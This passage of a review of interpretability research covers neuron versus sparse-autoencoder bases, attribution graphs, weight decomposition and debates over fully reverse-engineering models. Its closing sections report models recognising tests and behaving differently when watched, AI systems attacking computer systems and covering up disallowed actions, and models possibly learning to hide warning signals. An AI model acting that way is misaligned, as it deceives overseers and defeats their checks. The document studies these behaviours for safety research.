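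Practical results were disappointing too. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better when built on a model's raw activations than on autoencoder features. The team shifted its effort to other methods. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warned that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The fact that a feature is easy to label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use it.

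### Back to single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used the neurons directly to trace how models compute their answers. Autoencoders had seemed necessary because neurons were hard to interpret.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, made a much broader case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce the original evidence for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, and now argued that he and others had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, he came to think that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. In another well-known case, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris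 Olah had thought that the network was storing the feature in this combination for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, whereas they should have been the most confusing if scarcity makes networks mix unrelated features. This is stronger evidence than the reinterpreted examples, though it comes from image models.

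For language models, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier results were far worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

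Cammarata's "one job" can include varied uses. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts the later uses as offshoots of the first. A Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. Almost any neuron would meet a loose enough standard, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects a change in what researchers count.

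According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations, which are often the hardest to interpret, contribute little, though Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies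 here too.

Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's functions by its connections. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

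They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron under study and tested whether it could predict the neuron's behaviour. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. In a harder simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

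### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret the neurons' output vectors. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of one vector on each coordinate of another.

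Anthropic computes the J-lens by averaging Jacobians over many token positions, which gives one linear map for each layer. The map translates a vector at that layer into related tokens and partly accounts for what later layers usually do with it. Direct logit attribution skips those layers. Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, so an October 2026 version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

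One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why outputs matter. It adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when one is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output has the same meaning in both cases, but someone who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

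Here, a neuron has one job if it adds one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

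This 1% is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 2 to 4%, because a neuron can have varied inputs and a consistent output. Some neurons do still have mixed inputs, and *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 3 270M. One neuron responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and another to chemical, biological and software-related passages. The DUNE method split the first into 24 subunits and the second into 19, some of which had much more specific subjects. But these are selected examples from a model over 100 times smaller than the Qwen models.

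### How many neurons matter at once

The 2.9% result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router or experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

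| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron had one clear job, fully explaining how the largest Gemma model processed one token would involve about 286,000 neurons. That makes complete explanations hard, but it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

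inneratom-ai also found reasons to discount the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Routing may also make expert neurons look more specialised than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. It has not yet checked this in the model Tigges and colleagues used.

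### Neurons and the stream between them

None of this refutes the 2021 bandwidth argument, which was about the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that well-trained models near full capacity compress features in the stream but not in their MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression far more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A model might be able to correct the resulting errors, but she doubts that this would be worthwhile. She also cites results from parameter decomposition, a method that splits up a model's weights, in which MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons.

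The 2026 studies do challenge the reason for turning away from neurons. Elhage and colleagues had written that the clearest way to understand MLP layers would require individually interpretable neurons, "which we've had limited success finding". That accurately described their results and left open whether such neurons existed. The later success may come partly from better tools and partly from different models. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI's 2023 project studied, has no gated neurons.

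Turner, Wu and Batson, at Anthropic, still described neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their main concern was a problem that would remain even if every unit had a clear meaning. Many units share the narrow stream, so the product of weights that the 2021 method uses to measure a direct connection can be large for two unrelated units. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections between learned features that went unused over millions of tokens, because the connected features were never active together.

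## From late 2022: tracing whole computations, and the dispute over full reverse engineering

Even if every neuron or feature had a clear meaning, researchers would still need to know how these parts interact to produce a prediction. The 2021 method was to list every route from input to output, but the number of routes grows very quickly with the number of layers.

### Too many paths

At each attention layer, a route either continues along the residual stream or goes through one of the layer's H heads. That makes 1 + H choices per layer, and (1 + H)^L routes through L layers. The table compares the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied with a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small. Both have 12 heads per layer.

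| Heads on the route | Routes, 2 layers | Routes, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 or more | 0 | about 23 trillion |
| Total | 169 | about 23 trillion |

About three quarters of the routes in the larger model go through 11 or 12 heads. This count leaves out the MLP layers, Q-composition and K-composition.

A route through two or more heads is a virtual attention head. If head h1 feeds head h2 through V-composition, the pair has its own attention pattern, A^h2 A^h1, and its own OV matrix, W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1. For example, two previous-token heads in a row act like one head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but not heads that attended two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this. They also thought virtual heads might suit tasks too small to need a whole head, such as tracking whether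 a text is in the past tense.

No virtual head seemed important in the two-layer model, but 144 small effects could still add up. Researchers can't simply switch virtual heads off, because they exist only in the expanded equations. Elhage and colleagues got around this by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save its attention patterns, which all later runs reuse.
2. Let each head read only the token embeddings. Save the heads' outputs but add none of them to the stream, so that the loss reflects the direct path alone.
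3. Add the outputs saved in run 2. The predictions now include every head acting alone, but no virtual heads, because the second-layer heads could not read the first layer's output in run 2. Save the new outputs.
4. Add the outputs saved in run 3, which include the second layer's response to the first.

All 144 virtual heads together produced the drop in loss from run 3 to run 4, which was small. The second-layer heads acting alone contributed more. Composition still matters, because the saved attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition, which induction heads depend on.

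### From all paths to one prompt

In late 2022, Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Middle heads pass this on and steer later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name. The early heads influence the middle ones through V-composition, so V-composition matters for at least one task in a larger model.

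The circuit was complicated for a simple task. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, noted that it had over two dozen heads and that the analysis included no attempt to explain the MLP layers. Chris Olah pointed out in a 2023 addition to the 2021 paper that the circuit also covered only a narrow set of sentences.

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues. Both papers traced a model's computation on single prompts, including the MLP layers, using diagrams called attribution graphs.

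To make such a graph, they first replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder. For an input vector x, a transcoder computes the strength of each feature i as f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i), and approximates the MLP layer's output as the sum of f_i d_i, plus a constant. Each feature reads from its input using e_i and writes d_i to the output. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature might represent, for example, all the conjugations of a verb (Fortune, 2025).

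The researchers then recorded the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales on the prompt and held them fixed. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. The contribution of a source feature s to the input of a later feature t is

f_s × (e_t^T M d_s)

where the matrix M combines all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If s has strength 2 and the term in brackets is 0.7, s adds 1.4 to the input of t. Matrix multiplication adds up the routes, so nobody has to list them. This is close to Nanda's 2023 advice to follow only the paths between chosen endpoints.

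The full graph is still too large to read, so the researchers removed the features and links with little influence on the output and grouped related features by hand. They then tested the simplified graph by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One of their prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together, these raised the score of "Austin". The graph also had a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate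 step and doesn't only recall that Dallas goes with Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they don't show how well the method works on a typical prompt.

### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention hides why a head attended where it did. For "James Bond met James", a graph could show a head copying "Bond" from position 2. It would not show the previous-token head that made position 2 match the second "James", which is the main part of the induction mechanism.

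Measuring how the attention weight responds to a small change in its score does not solve this. If a head puts weight A on a token, the weight changes at a rate of A(1 − A) as that token's score changes. This rate is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but about 0.01 when A is 0.99, so heads that put nearly all their attention on one token look the least sensitive. Elhage and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, such methods could miss the previous token's role in induction.

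Anthropic researchers addressed the problem in July 2025 by explaining the score before the softmax. If the current token's vector is a sum of features a_i u_i and an earlier token's vector is a sum of features b_j v_j, the score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i^T W_QK v_j)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In an induction head, the pair "this token is James" and "the previous token was James" should contribute a lot.

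In November 2025, Anthropic used query and key features to study how "harm pressure" affects Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, and an intervention restored it to 93%. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate transcoders for GPT-2's queries and keys as part of an attempt to replace all of the model's attention and MLP layers with readable parts. These transcoders have about 10 to 20 features active per token.

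Transcoders also make errors. An attribution graph includes the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output as an "error node", but doesn't show how that difference arises. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained.

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs exactly and still get the steps wrong. Suppose one MLP layer computes b = ReLU(a), and the next computes c = ReLU(2b). A single transcoder feature, f = ReLU(a), can write f as the first layer's output and 2f as the second's. This uses one active feature instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. The graph then shows a producing c directly, so someone relying on it would not expect that changing b in the real model would change c.

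Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives. They are particularly concerned about identifiability, or whether the evidence can single out one explanation. In the example above, the layers' outputs on ordinary inputs fit both accounts, but an intervention on b would distinguish them.

### Splitting up the weights

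In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoders describe a model using functions of a different form from its own. This makes it hard to use the explanation to edit the model's weights or to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of text. Their method, developed mainly at Goodfire, breaks up the weights themselves.

It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces u_c v_c^T, plus a small leftover matrix. For an input x, each piece contributes u_c (v_c · x), so it reads along v_c and writes along u_c. If v_c · x is zero, the piece contributes nothing for that token. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

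A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. Training pushes these estimates down so that few pieces count as necessary. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is fully or partly removed.

The last requirement prevents pieces from looking unnecessary just because their effects cancel. Suppose 50 pieces each raise an output score by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1. Removing all 100 changes nothing. Removing each with probability one half typically changes the score by about 5. But removing only the 50 that raise it lowers the score by 50. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, while the new one searches for the most damaging ones.

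Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, just over half as many as GPT-2 small. Compared with transcoders, it achieved a better balance between using few parts and reproducing the model's output, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. Some of the parts it found in attention layers spanned several heads. The researchers built attribution graphs from the parts and used what they learned to edit how the model predicts emoticons. The edit is useful evidence because they had to predict correctly, from their account of the weights, what a change would do. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model close to the size of Claude.

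J Bostock pointed out in a reply on *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) that if neurons are as interpretable as Goodfire's other work suggests, researchers could trace circuits in the original network without training transcoders. Arora and colleagues had already traced some computations this way.

### Can anyone fully reverse-engineer a large model?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in 2025 to stop pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that this goal still seemed "far out of reach". They added that approximation errors showed no sign of going away and that models might spread features across several layers.

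Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers remove one. If a head adds 3 to a score and other heads add an extra 2 when it is removed, the score falls by only 1, so the experiment understates what the head normally does. Models also increasingly work through long conversations and use external tools, which is much more complicated than predicting one token.

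Nanda and colleagues did not rule out success with more time and investment, or ask everyone else to stop. Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, described Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead".

Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for continuing. His team trains new models with sparse connections. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head) can be enough to explain a behaviour about as complex as the one Wang and colleagues studied. A researcher can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

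The test was also somewhat stricter than the one for the 2022 circuit, because Gao's team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole pretraining distribution instead of over examples of the task. But these models were built to be easier to understand, and Gao acknowledged that this makes the comparison harder. Randomly chosen neurons in these models were also much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. He proposed aiming next for an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

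Gao thought the field had good ways to measure progress, such as replacing a model's activations with values predicted from explanations and checking whether the model still works. Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests he knew. He took this as a reason to aim for higher scores, and accepted that full understanding might be impossible.

A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal made sense. They argued that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Another commenter wondered whether researchers might find explanations that each hold for one kind of data, but none that holds for all of it.

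Cammarata is more optimistic because he thinks researchers can study the original neurons directly and have many AI agents run the experiments. He describes his retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He also reports similar results for neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

AI agents could make it practical to describe millions of neurons, which would have been far too much work in 2021. Explaining how the neurons interact is still harder than describing them, because a single token can involve hundreds of thousands of them. So far, researchers have completely explained small circuits and partly explained large models. This doesn't show that the same methods will explain a large model completely.

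### Does safety work need a full explanation?

Nanda and colleagues argue that partial understanding can already help with some of the safety problems that motivated the 2021 paper.

Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. Anthropic researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test. Sparse autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler method.

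Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend judging interpretability by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. One is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They suggest trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning.

Gao replied that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works. He compared simpler methods to changing a program's settings until it runs, without knowing what was wrong. A commenter added that if developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide the signal. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade, though nobody in the exchange offered an experiment showing this.

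testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, returned to the 2021 paper's concern about unexpected behaviour after Goodfire published its neuron results. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail on the rare prompts that matter most for safety, so high average accuracy doesn't settle the question.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining models, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gave was that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people reading their outputs may miss more. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed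 actions, and investigators needed to know why.

One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanations, so they checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

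Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in open models to detect harmful text and to steer the models. They chose the neurons by looking at what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their main advantage is that they need no labels or further training. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

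Neurons were also useful for checking whether a model still has dangerous knowledge, which a classifier of harmful text does not address. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" such knowledge, then check that it does worse on questions about it. A low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. Shone and Dunlap examined public models after attempts to make them unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
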